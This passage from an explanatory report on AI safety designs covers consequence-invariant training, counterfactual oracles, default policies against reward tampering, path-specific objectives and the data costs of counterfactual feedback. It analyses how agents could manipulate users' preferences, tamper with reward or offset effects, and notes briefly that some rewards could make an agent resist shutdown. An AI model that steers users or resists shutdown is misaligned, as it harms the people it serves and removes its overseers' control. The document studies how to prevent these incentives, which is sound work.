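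The dataset stays fixed for the whole training run. If a published forecast turns out badly, the outcome can become an ordinary record in a larger dataset for a later run, but nobody may use it to adjust the current predictor or to choose between saved versions. Bengio and colleagues also rule out using deployment outcomes to decide which future predictors to keep. A company could find this rule hard to follow, since dropping a product whose forecasts had bad results would break it.

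The predictor may still learn about consequences. Its model of the world treats a published answer as an intervention, so it can estimate

$$Q\big(y\mid x,\operatorname{do}(\tilde Q=q)\big),$$

the probability of $y$ if someone publishes the value $q$. In the newspaper example, the right answer to "How likely is a run if the paper prints 50%?" is 47.6%. This question has a single answer, and the predictor can learn it without looking for a fixed point. No training signal may pass back through the published value $q$. To teach the predictor how people react, Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the dataset.

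### Consequence-invariant training

Consequence-invariant training never uses the effects of a model's deployed outputs as a signal. Bengio and colleagues express this mathematically as the condition that swapping the possible futures would not change training.

A shuffle $\sigma$ pairs each possible world with another that has the same past, in a way that preserves the prior probability of every event. Swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses is an example. Write $\sigma y$ for the statement that $y$ becomes after the shuffle, and $\sigma Q$ for the predictor that answers each question as $Q$ would answer its shuffled version. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

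$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)$$

for every shuffle. A training objective is consequence-invariant if it gives $Q$ and $\sigma Q$ the same loss. The training process must also be as likely to move from $\sigma Q$ to $\sigma Q'$ as from $Q$ to $Q'$.

Suppose a future coin toss can hand a contract to either of two otherwise interchangeable firms, and an objective gives a bonus to predictors whose published answers help the first firm. After a shuffle that swaps the firms, the bonus goes to different predictors, so the objective fails the condition. An objective that measures only the distance from $P_n$ can pass, because shuffling doesn't change $P_n$. The proof is short. The shuffle leaves the dataset alone and preserves the prior, so

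$$P_n(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)=\frac{P_0(\sigma y,\sigma x,D_n)}{P_0(\sigma x,D_n)}=\frac{P_0(y,x,D_n)}{P_0(x,D_n)}=P_n(y\mid x).$$

Bengio and colleagues impose the condition on training rather than on each intermediate predictor, because a partly trained predictor makes lopsided errors. The condition is also unrelated to accuracy, so a predictor that answers 50% to everything satisfies it perfectly.

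In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and publishing a forecast of "up" can set the chance of an upward step anywhere between a quarter and three-quarters. One shuffle exchanges up and down. An invariant predictor that pushes the number up at −3 must push it down equally hard at +3, so it can't drive the number towards +10 from every position. But it can hold the number near zero, because exchanging up and down leaves zero unchanged. Invariance therefore protects only against steering towards outcomes that some shuffle would move elsewhere, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how many such shuffles exist in a realistic world.

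### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even with a neutral objective, training might accidentally produce a dangerous predictor. To define "dangerous", people first specify a harmful event $H$. A guardrail in the surrounding software then uses the predictor to estimate how much publishing an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of $H$ ($\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of $H$). It blocks the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor is dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, its answers raise the log-odds of $H$ under the posterior $P_n$ by more than a set limit compared with publishing nothing.

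At any training step $t$, the main theorem says,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Both factors refer to loss bands, which are groups of predictors with nearly equal training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of randomly initialised predictors in any band that are dangerous before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous fraction of any band. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 1,000.

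The proof is that within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over bands is too. This bound is useful only if the two factors are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but don't prove.

Bengio and colleagues' argument for $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot, where severe harm to 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, only a fraction $10^{-20000}$ would make all 10,000. They say that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's errors are often far from independent. One misconception, such as that a certain tone of message is harmless, could produce thousands of errors at once, and the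 fraction might then be closer to 1% than to $10^{-20000}$.

For $C_{\text{bad}}$, they argue that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only through an accidental correlation with something that affects training. The theorem assumes that the enrichment is limited. The step from consequence-invariance to a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is unproven, and much of the safety case depends on it. Nobody can calculate either factor in practice. Testers who found many dangerous predictors in a narrow band could refute a claimed value, but a failed search wouldn't confirm it.

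Other premises remain open. The posterior itself must be safe behind the guardrail over a whole series of answers, which doesn't follow from checking each answer separately. Statements about facts must keep their intended meaning where the data contain mostly claims. The prior and the data must not have been chosen to favour some outcome. Bengio and colleagues specify what the system that sorts facts from claims must do, but don't supply an algorithm for it. The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or predictors that interact.

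### Who chooses the fixed point

The predictor says what would happen after each possible announcement, but something still has to decide which number to announce. Bengio and colleagues give this job to the surrounding software, which they call the Scaffold. It looks for a value that the predictor would still endorse after publication:

$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\operatorname{do}(\tilde Q=q)\big).$$

This is the same fixed-point condition. The software chooses between fixed points because training can't do so neutrally. A training signal that favoured one fixed point over another would reward the predictor for the consequences of its predictions.

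In the newspaper example, the Scaffold finds fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. It must choose among them by explicit rules that people have written and can audit. One acceptable rule is to take the value with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If a bank run counts as harm, the Scaffold announces 10%, which still influences events by helping to keep the bank safe. If there is no fixed point, as with the officials and the Covid forecast, the Scaffold can pick the value that comes closest to satisfying the condition.

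Heitzig wants to remove this choice too, and proposes replacing it with the set-valued answer described in the previous section. The predictor estimates the reaction to each hypothetical announcement, which may be a set of numbers, and a fixed search procedure finds the set to report. This division also avoids the difficulty of scoring sets, because the predictor reports only single probabilities. An ordinary proper scoring rule therefore works, provided that no training signal passes back through the search.

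Even a rule that always gives a single answer can depend heavily on one estimate. The search starts from the probability of a run if the paper publishes nothing. If readers react to a range as they would to some number inside it, a starting estimate of 59% gives the interval from 10% to 59%, while an estimate of 61% gives the interval from 61% to 90%. A small error in the estimate, or a small push to it, would therefore change the message completely. Heitzig's more even-handed variant avoids the jump by reporting 10% to 90% in both cases. Heitzig also leaves open how to learn the reactions to announcements that nobody makes, since only the outcome of the actual announcement can be observed.

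### What each design hides

These designs all cut the link between an answer's effects and its score, but in different places.

| Design | What it hides | From whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The answer, in episodes that count | Everyone who might act on it | Some answers go unused, and the question must resolve without them |
| A question about a world without the predictor | The predictor's influence | The imagined world | The scenario can contradict the data |
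| Consequence-invariant training | What happens after publication | The training process | Errors seen in use can't correct the predictor until a later run |

Erasure also gives a stronger guarantee, because its proof covers an oracle that is already trying to maximise its score. Consequence-invariant training aims to avoid producing a system that pursues outcomes. If training produced one anyway, it would be among the rare predictors that the bound is supposed to cover, and the remaining protection would be a guardrail that relies on its own estimates of harm.

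In return, consequence-invariant training lets people read every answer that passes the guardrail, and it can handle questions whose outcome depends on the forecast. For the flood warning in the previous section, the predictor could estimate how many residents each possible announcement would leave trapped, though it has to infer residents' reactions from other data. The guardrail and Heitzig's search also need an estimate of what happens without an answer, which a designer could get from occasional erasures.

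## How the choice of default policy changes the agent's incentives

The design of a counterfactual oracle already sets the default, which is that nobody reads the answer. Designers of an agent that acts in the world have to choose a default themselves. The proofs offer little guidance, because the construction by Armstrong and colleagues makes a learning process uninfluenceable under any default. The agent then has no reason to steer the feedback, but the people giving it have lived through the default and may be uninformed, misled or out of date.

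### One gridworld, seven defaults

The rocks-and-diamonds board, where the reward function favours rocks until the user corrects it and each tile flips one setting, shows how much depends on the choice. Everitt and colleagues work out only the default that goes to the user and stays there, but the same rules give the results for others:

| Default policy | Diamond setting | Rock setting | What earns the agent reward |
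|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | −1 | +1 | Rocks and no diamonds |
| Visit the user and stay | +1 | −1 | Diamonds and no rocks |
| Step once onto the diamond tile | +1 | +1 | Both minerals |
| Step once onto the rock tile | −1 | −1 | An empty goal area |
| Try each tile once, then visit the user | +1 | −1 | Diamonds and no rocks |
| Visit the user, then try each tile once | −1 | +1 | Rocks and no diamonds |
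| Wander at random | Varies | Varies | Depends on the average settings |

If the default is to stand still, the user would never get a chance to correct the reward function, so the agent gathers rocks even if it knows that the user wants diamonds. As with the vase penalty, a correction from the real user doesn't change the agent's score.

With the diamond-tile default policy, the agent gathers both minerals without going near the tile. It has no incentive to tamper, yet it gets the score that tampering would have produced. A default policy that investigates everything works well if it ends with the user and badly if it ends with the tiles.

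An agent can't predict which way an imaginary random walk would have gone, so it maximises its average reward over the possible walks. Suppose the diamond setting would end at $+1$ in 55% of walks and the rock setting in 45%. A diamond is worth 0.1 on average and a rock −0.1. The agent still gathers diamonds, but for a tenth of the usual reward, so a small penalty elsewhere could stop it.

The default policy's timing also matters, because the counterfactual objective scores each time step with the reward function that would have been in place at that step. If the default takes ten steps to reach the user, rocks earn reward for those ten steps, and an agent with a rock beside the goal area may push it in. Designers could avoid this by scoring every step with the last counterfactual reward function.

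### What the imagined person has lived through

If the default is to do nothing, the imagined person has seen an idle machine or no machine. The agent can't have manipulated this person, but the person has had nothing to react to. The agent earns reward for following the instructions that would have been in place without it, including any mistakes in them. This works well if people would have given feedback unprompted, like the author of the note in the envelope.

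In some jobs, doing nothing has drastic effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where inaction probably means a crash. Their example concerns penalties for side effects, which compare the actual world with a default one. An agent with counterfactual feedback could keep driving, but its reward would depend on what people would say after a crash. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests following the road as a better default, but warns that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task.

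If the default is a trusted policy that asks the user questions, the imagined user has a chance to correct the agent, and the agent then earns reward for following the corrected instructions. Everitt and colleagues want the default policy to influence the feedback as little as possible, but it has to contact the user to get corrections. Its questions can be leading, and a list of questions directs attention to some matters and away from others. Because the policy is fixed, designers can at least inspect its questions in advance.

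If the default policy only learns, the imagined person has answered questions for the whole period, and the agent earns reward for acting on everything they would have revealed. But without limits on how it learns, the imagined policy might interrogate people or experiment on them. The agent wouldn't need to do this itself, but its reward function would come from people who had been through it, and someone facing a month of questioning might say anything to end it. The longer the imagined questioning lasts, the less real evidence the agent has about how it would have gone.

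A random default policy makes most sense where single actions are harmless, as in a recommendation feed. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would ideally like to know how people's preferences would develop if they could see and process all the available content. Nobody can collect such data, so the paper instead uses a recommender that picks items at random, which at least removes the recommender's own aims. The system then earns part of its reward for showing items that a person with this random feed would have liked. The random feed isn't neutral, because if most of the available posts are about politics, the imagined person has read mostly about politics.

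The easiest option is to use a snapshot of the starting state, since it needs a record instead of a simulation. The imagined person has experienced nothing since the first day, so the agent earns reward for satisfying the preferences the person had then. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal very crude, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

A snapshot does more harm when it is used as the baseline for a penalty. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes an interference problem that arises when designers penalise an agent for any departure from the starting state. The agent then has a reason to prevent changes that people make, because those changes count against it. Carroll and colleagues similarly warn that a recommender that only minimised the distance from users' initial preferences would try to keep those preferences static. Judging new actions by a user's old preferences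 need not have this effect, as long as the user's present preferences can't affect the score in some other way.

### The path-specific objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, put these choices into one framework. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs, the market price of an asset and the program that computes an agent's reward may all be delicate. $Z$ denotes the delicate state and $S$ denotes the rest, which they call the robust state. The path-specific objective counts only those effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through $Z$.

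Let $G$ be the causal diagram and $G'$ the same diagram without the arrows that lead from actions and robust states into later delicate states. Let $a$ be the action under consideration, $\bar a$ a default action, $\pi$ the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, and $\epsilon$ the background facts. The objective is

$$\mathcal U^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon)=\mathrm{SE}_{G'}(a,\bar a;\mathcal U,\epsilon),$$

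where $\mathrm{SE}_{G'}$ is the change in total reward $\mathcal U$ from taking $a$ instead of $\bar a$ when the change can spread only along the arrows of $G'$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which action is best, this equals

$$\mathcal U_{\pi,\mathbf Z_{\bar a},a}(\epsilon).$$

This is the total reward when the agent takes $a$ but the delicate state develops as it would have after $\bar a$. No path in $G'$ leads from the action to $Z$, so the agent has no control incentive on $Z$.

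In the earlier social media example, showing provocative posts instead of calm ones has an ordinary effect of $50-40=+10$ points. The path-specific effect is $35-40=-5$, because it leaves out the 15 points that come from changing the user's opinions.

The designers still have to decide what $Z$ would have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines, which supply a value $\bar z$ for the delicate state $n$ steps after the current time $t$:

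| Baseline | Value used for the delicate state | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | $\bar z\sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)$ | Designers can simulate a default policy $\bar\pi$ |
| State | $\bar z\sim\hat p(z_{t+n}\mid z_t,s_t)$ | Designers know roughly how the state develops by itself |
| Fixed | $\bar z=z_t$, or the initial value $z_0$ | Designers can record the state and expect little change |

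Here $p_{\bar\pi}$ is the distribution that results from following $\bar\pi$ for $n$ steps, and $\hat p$ is a rule the designers write. If we replace $\bar\pi$ with the agent's own policy $\pi$ and include the real effects of its action, we get back the ordinary objective and its incentives. The value of $\bar z$ must not depend on the action under consideration, even indirectly.

The counterfactual reward function is the special case in which the delicate state $Z$ is the implemented reward function $\Theta_t$ and the policy baseline uses π-safe. The reward at each step is then $R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)$, as before. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this version also assumes that $Z$ can't affect $S$ directly, which is the privacy condition in Everitt and colleagues' proof. An agent that plans with today's reward function uses a fixed baseline, as does the repaired feed that predicts clicks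 from the user's original opinions.

Without the privacy condition, the system's incentives depend on where designers substitute the default preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' recommender, the actual user picks an item from a list, and the default preferences are used only to score the pick. A user whose preferences have moved away from the default will pick items that score badly, so the system can gain by keeping the user's real preferences near the default ones. The path-specific objective removes this incentive because it uses the default preferences to determine the pick as well as the score.

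The drawback is that the score depends on a hybrid world that nobody can observe. Suppose the posts affect which accounts a user follows, and those accounts affect both later clicks and later opinions. To calculate the clicks, the designers need to know which accounts the user would follow after provocative posts, but to calculate the opinions, they need to know which accounts the same user would follow after calm ones. No experiment can put one person in both conditions, so Farquhar and colleagues conclude that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine these effects. Designers can determine them with a simulator that runs both histories with the same background facts, or by making extra assumptions about how the two histories relate.

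Even an exact calculation removes only the agent's incentive to influence the delicate state, and its actions could still damage that state as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, stability: actions not aimed at the delicate state are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut under random fumbling. Political beliefs might be stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. No test confirms that a system is stable the way a single harmful example can show that it isn't.

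### From the start, or from now

The formulas in the table begin from the present state, $s_t$ and $z_t$. Everitt and colleagues' algorithm goes back to the first state and imagines that the agent has followed π-safe ever since. The same default policy therefore gives two different designs. Lindner and colleagues write the corresponding pair for a policy of inaction as

$$T(s_t\mid s_0,\pi_{\text{inaction}})\quad\text{and}\quad T(s_t\mid s_{t-1},\pi_{\text{inaction}}),$$

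where $T$ gives the probability of each state at time $t$. The first expression starts from the initial state, and the second restarts from the previous one.

Suppose the social media feed has to include a few provocative posts for variety, and as a side effect the user's click rate on them rises from 35% by one point a week. If the default policy of showing calm posts is imagined from the start, provocative posts always score 35 against 40 for calm ones, and the feed continues to favour calm posts. If the default restarts every week, it begins from the user's current opinions. After six weeks, provocative posts score 41, and the feed starts to favour them. The feed never gained by changing the user, but each restart made the earlier changes part of the baseline.

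Simulating the default policy from the start avoids this, but the simulated user becomes less like the real one over time. Suppose an assistant teaches someone Spanish, which they wouldn't have learned under the default policy. Years later, the assistant's reward still comes from a simulated user who can't read Spanish and sees no point in Spanish books. Errors in the simulation also accumulate. Farquhar and colleagues attribute an earlier method's weak results over many time steps to such divergence, because the method didn't update its comparison worlds to match each new decision.

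Researchers who study side effects have faced the same choice when penalizing an agent for departing from the default world. In one example discussed by Lindner and colleagues, an agent earns reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the default policy runs from the start, the vase breaks in the default world, so after collecting its reward the agent can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. This behavior is called offsetting. Restarting the default policy at each step removes the incentive, because the agent then gains nothing by undoing what it has already done.

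But some undoing is useful. If an agent opens the front door to go shopping, the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. With a restarted default, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task, a distinction that restarting can't capture. It suggests imagining the default policy running from the start and also rewarding the agent for every moment the vase remains intact. Lindner and colleagues object that continuing rewards can outweigh later side effects and give the agent a reason to resist being shut down. They regard the problem as unsolved.

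Counterfactual feedback rewards the agent for serving the imagined user's wishes, not for making the real user resemble the imagined one. If the real user's preferences can't affect the score, the agent has no reason under either default to repair an accidental change to them. With a restarted default, it goes on to serve the changed person, while with the original default it serves the person they would have been.

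### When preferences change anyway

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine whose preferences should count when both time and the AI system can change them. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His rewards depend on which Bob is judging:

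| Who judges | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system maximises the sum of the rewards he reports at each step. Over three steps, doing nothing earns $3\times10=30$, while showing him conspiracy theories earns $-100+100+100=100$, so the system shows him the theories. Over two steps, showing him the theories would earn 0 and doing nothing would earn 20, so the system has an incentive to influence Bob only when the horizon is long enough.

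Scoring by Bob's initial preferences prevents the conversion if he starts in his natural state. If he starts out influenced, the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step and draws him back in if he loses interest, regardless of what he now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodically collecting new preferences may not help, because a locked-in person may ask for more of the same.

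Their natural shifts reward is the closest of their objectives to the designs discussed here. It scores each step by the preferences that the person would have had at that time if the system had done nothing:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, $R_\theta$ is the corresponding reward function, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Without the system, Bob would return to his natural state by the second step. So if he starts out influenced, the best plan is to show him conspiracy theories once, for a reward of 100 instead of −100, and then stop.

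If the system makes a new plan at every step, it never stops showing Bob conspiracy theories once he is influenced. Each plan starts from his current, influenced state and recommends one more conspiracy theory, which keeps him influenced for the next plan. Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system accidentally shows him a conspiracy theory. If the system follows its original plan, it goes back to doing nothing, which earns 10 instead of −100, but if it replans after the accident, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories permanently.

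Allowing for natural change can still improve on the snapshot. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, a hypothetical user of a therapy chatbot, who at first endorses his own unhealthy ways of thinking but would have come to question them in time. A chatbot rewarded by his initial preferences encourages the unhealthy thinking indefinitely. If the reward instead followed the natural shifts in his preferences, it would change to reflect his change of mind.

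Their verdict on natural shifts is nonetheless mixed. The objective doesn't reward helping people develop beyond where they would have got by themselves, and it can still reward harmful influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of becoming a poet but would be miserable as one. He would keep that dream if left alone, so his default preferences reward a system for pushing him into poetry. His unhappiness once he becomes a poet doesn't affect the score. Similarly, a user who has never experienced a clickbait feed would still click eagerly, so the system serves clickbait to the real user, who lost faith in it long ago.

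Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each recommends for Bob, Derek, the clickbait user and Diana. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise, but she would be glad of the nudges once she had started. Bob starts in his natural state.

| Whose preferences count | Bob | Derek | Feed user | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Convert | Leave alone | News until the last step | Nudge |
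| The person's at the end | Convert | Push until the last step | News | Nudge |
| The person's at the start | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| Those they would have had without the system | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait | Leave alone |
| The person's at each moment, if the plan leaves natural change intact | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait until disillusioned | Leave alone |
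| One set that the designers declare correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| All of them, each of which must rate the plan at least as high as inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |

Initial and natural preferences give the same results here because none of the four people's preferences would have changed without the system. Without a hand-picked set of preferences, only two objectives avoid converting Bob, pushing Derek and serving clickbait, and both do so by never departing from the default. For the feed, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as doing nothing because a feed ranked by users' votes would show it, but they admit that this choice of default is somewhat arbitrary.

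Diana's rewards are identical to Bob's, so a formula that uses only the rewards must treat the two cases alike, even though many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right choice. A critic could answer that the rewards leave something out, or that natural Bob should have rated his conversion far below −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own rating, and the two could go on responding to each other with more extreme ratings forever.

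These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it often does. They also assume that the designers know everyone's preferences and how those preferences change, so better measurement alone wouldn't remove the conflict. Carroll and colleagues see a trade-off between systems that rarely do anything and systems whose designers decide which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Much of the purpose of tutors and therapy chatbots is to influence people. Without a tutor, a student might never discover physics and so see no value in physics lessons. A tutor scored by those default preferences would have little reason to teach physics.

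## Calculations of the cost in data, modelling and computation

After choosing a default policy, designers have to find out what feedback people would give under it. They can run the default some of the time and record the feedback, but users then lose part of the service. They can instead estimate the feedback from other records, which avoids that loss but requires assumptions that they may be unable to check with those records.

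### The price of hidden answers

A counterfactual oracle learns only from erased answers. If each answer is erased with probability $p$ and training needs $n$ scored examples, people have to ask roughly $n/p$ questions and lose the answers to $n$ of them. For $n=1{,}000$ and $p=0.01$, that means 100,000 questions. The table shows other erasure rates for a service that gets 1,000 questions a day.

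| Chance of erasure | Questions asked | Answers lost | Answers read meanwhile | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 days |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10 days |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 2.7 years |

The loss is 1,000 answers in every row. A lower rate spreads it over more questions, but training takes longer and more people read answers from a half-trained oracle. Hiding all of the first 1,000 answers and then lowering the rate to 1% would be better, because the loss is the same but it takes one day and nobody reads the worst answers. The scoring-rule proof still holds as long as the schedule doesn't depend on the oracle's answers.

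The erasures have to continue for the oracle to keep up with a changing world. At 1%, the service collects ten new examples a day, so if a market crash makes the old examples useless, the service needs another 100 days to replace them. A low rate also delays the discovery of rare failures. If the oracle gives harmful answers to one unusual kind of question, people will read 99 of those answers on average before the judge scores one.

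When the outcome is expensive to measure, the lost answers may matter less than the expense of measuring. If doctors have to test a treatment after each erasure and a test costs \$10,000, then scoring 1,000 answers costs \$10 million at any erasure rate. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions under one erasure, which reduces the number of erased episodes but not the number of lost answers. With ten questions per episode, the oracle needs 100 erased episodes for 1,000 scored answers instead of 1,000 episodes.

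### Erasure as the choice of a training example

In machine-learning terms, erasing an answer means selecting that episode for training. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* makes this point in its title. Supervised learning trains a system on questions paired with correct answers, called labels, and here the label is the measured outcome. Unlike in common practice, the system answers before the draw selects the episode, nobody sees a selected answer before the label is fixed, and training never stops.

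The usual arithmetic of supervised learning therefore gives an idea of how large $n$ has to be. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, quote the standard bound for a fixed predictor of yes-or-no answers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate measured on $n$ random examples differs from the true one by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

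With 1,000 examples, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 4.3 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 examples, which requires 1.84 million questions at a 1% erasure rate. These figures cover only checking a finished oracle. Training one may take more or less data, depending on how much it has already learned.

In the version that *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes, people label the selected cases by hand. Their time is the main expense, so they label only a small fraction of cases. The post describes even this precaution as excessive for most systems. The method is useful because it is fairly inexpensive and should still work in extreme cases.

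Training is exactly equivalent to supervised learning only if it skips the answers that people read. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula instead gives those answers a reward of zero. This doesn't change which answer has the highest expected reward, but it can greatly affect a system that has to estimate rewards from samples.

Suppose the system tries one answer in $N$ episodes, and the answer's score when erased has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If training skips the other episodes, the estimate of $\mu$ has variance $\sigma^2/(pN)$. If the zeros go into the average, the system has to divide the result by $p$ to recover $\mu$, and the variance becomes

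$$\frac{\sigma^2+(1-p)\mu^2}{pN}.$$

With $\mu=10$, $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.01$, the zeros make the variance 100 times larger. The system would need 10 million questions to match the precision it gets from 100,000 with skipping. The extra noise comes from the random mixture of zeros and tens, and it disappears if the designers shift the scores so that their average is close to zero.

With a squared-error penalty, zero is a perfect score. At a 1% erasure rate, an answer that the system has tried 100 times has a 37% chance of never having been erased. If each unerased try scores zero, that answer will look perfect however bad it is, whereas skipping those tries would leave it without a score. Some learning methods avoid this problem because they multiply each update by the reward, so a reward of zero changes nothing. Skipping is simpler, and it is just as safe because the answers people read still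 have no effect on training.

### Running the default for some of the users

For an agent that acts in the world, designers can sometimes run the default policy on a random share of users, called a holdout group. When Twitter introduced its personalised timeline in 2016, it left out a random 1% of users worldwide, who continued to see posts in reverse chronological order from the accounts they followed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) reports that this group included nearly two million daily active accounts. Facebook has for years shown no advertisements to a random group of users. An earlier version of *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* gives the group's size as 0.5% of all users.

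A group of this size gives very precise averages. If two million people answer a yes-or-no question, the standard error is less than 0.04 percentage points. But the average doesn't determine what a particular user outside the group would have said under the default. Suppose 35% of the holdout group ask for more political posts, compared with 50% of everyone else. Among the people in that 50%, the share who would also have asked for them under the default could be anything from 0 to 70%, and a larger holdout group would not narrow this range.

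Designers may be able to use averages, by fitting a model to the holdout group's feedback and scoring the agent by what the model predicts for similar users. The agent would then have no reason to change anyone's opinions, provided the model uses only characteristics recorded before the agent acted. If the model used the accounts a person follows now, for example, the agent could raise its score by changing which accounts they follow.

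Holdout groups also suffer from spillover. Huszár and colleagues note that people in Twitter's control group still saw posts shared by people with personalised timelines. The control group therefore shows how people react when the default applies to them and the algorithm to almost everyone else. The two groups probably differ less than they would if the control group were isolated. Running the default in whole communities would reduce the spillover but leave far fewer independent cases to compare.

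The group also has to start early, as a 2023 experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points more likely to view Ukraine's president negatively. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no significant effect on their political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that people kept following accounts they had begun to follow because of the algorithm.

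The starting feed wasn't randomly assigned, so differences between the people who had chosen each feed could explain some of the asymmetry. Still, the result is a reason for caution about measuring a default by switching the agent off for a few weeks. The feedback would come from people the agent has already influenced, which suits a default that begins now but not one that is imagined to have been in place from the start.

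Neither company is reported to have used its holdout group to train a system on counterfactual feedback. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used Facebook's group to compare how much 53,083 people with and without advertisements valued the site, and found no significant difference. Twitter came closer, since it used differences between its groups to improve the personalised ranking, but Huszár and colleagues don't describe rewarding the ranking system according to the control group's preferences. If Twitter had simply favoured changes that widened the gap in engagement between the groups, it would have rewarded influence on users as well as better recommendations.

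### Reweighting other behaviour

Some defaults are too dangerous to run even once, such as doing nothing at the wheel of a moving car. Designers then have to work from records of other behaviour. The simplest method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded histories that the default would have been more likely to produce. If $\pi_D$ is the policy that produced the records and a history has $H$ steps, its weight is

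$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_D(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Multiplying each history's feedback by its weight and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the average feedback under the default. This works only if $\pi_D$ has some chance of taking each action that the default would take. If the agent has never gone to the user and stood still, we cannot learn what the user would have said by reweighting the agent's records.

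The weights grow quickly with the number of steps. Suppose the default always takes one particular action, and the recorded policy chose it half the time. Every matching step doubles the weight, so a ten-step history that matches throughout has a weight of $2^{10}=1{,}024$, and all others have a weight of zero. Of 100,000 recorded histories, only about 98 would have a nonzero weight, and getting 1,000 of them would take just over a million recorded histories. With twenty steps, it would take just over a billion.

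If the recorded policy matched the default 90% of the time at each step, more than a third of ten-step histories would count, each with a weight of only 2.9. But an agent that stays so close to the default has little room to outperform it. Jiang and Xie mention that companies use importance sampling for one-step decisions, often adding a small amount of random choice to make the records useful.

For a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) is a step. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes how small changes in the probability of each token multiply until a few samples dominate an update. If the probability ratio were 1.01 at every token, the weight would reach 145 after 500 tokens. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is a common measure of this problem. If 99 samples have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, together they are about as informative as four equally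 weighted samples. Capping the largest weight at 10 raises the effective sample size to about 60 but biases the estimate.

### Modelling people instead

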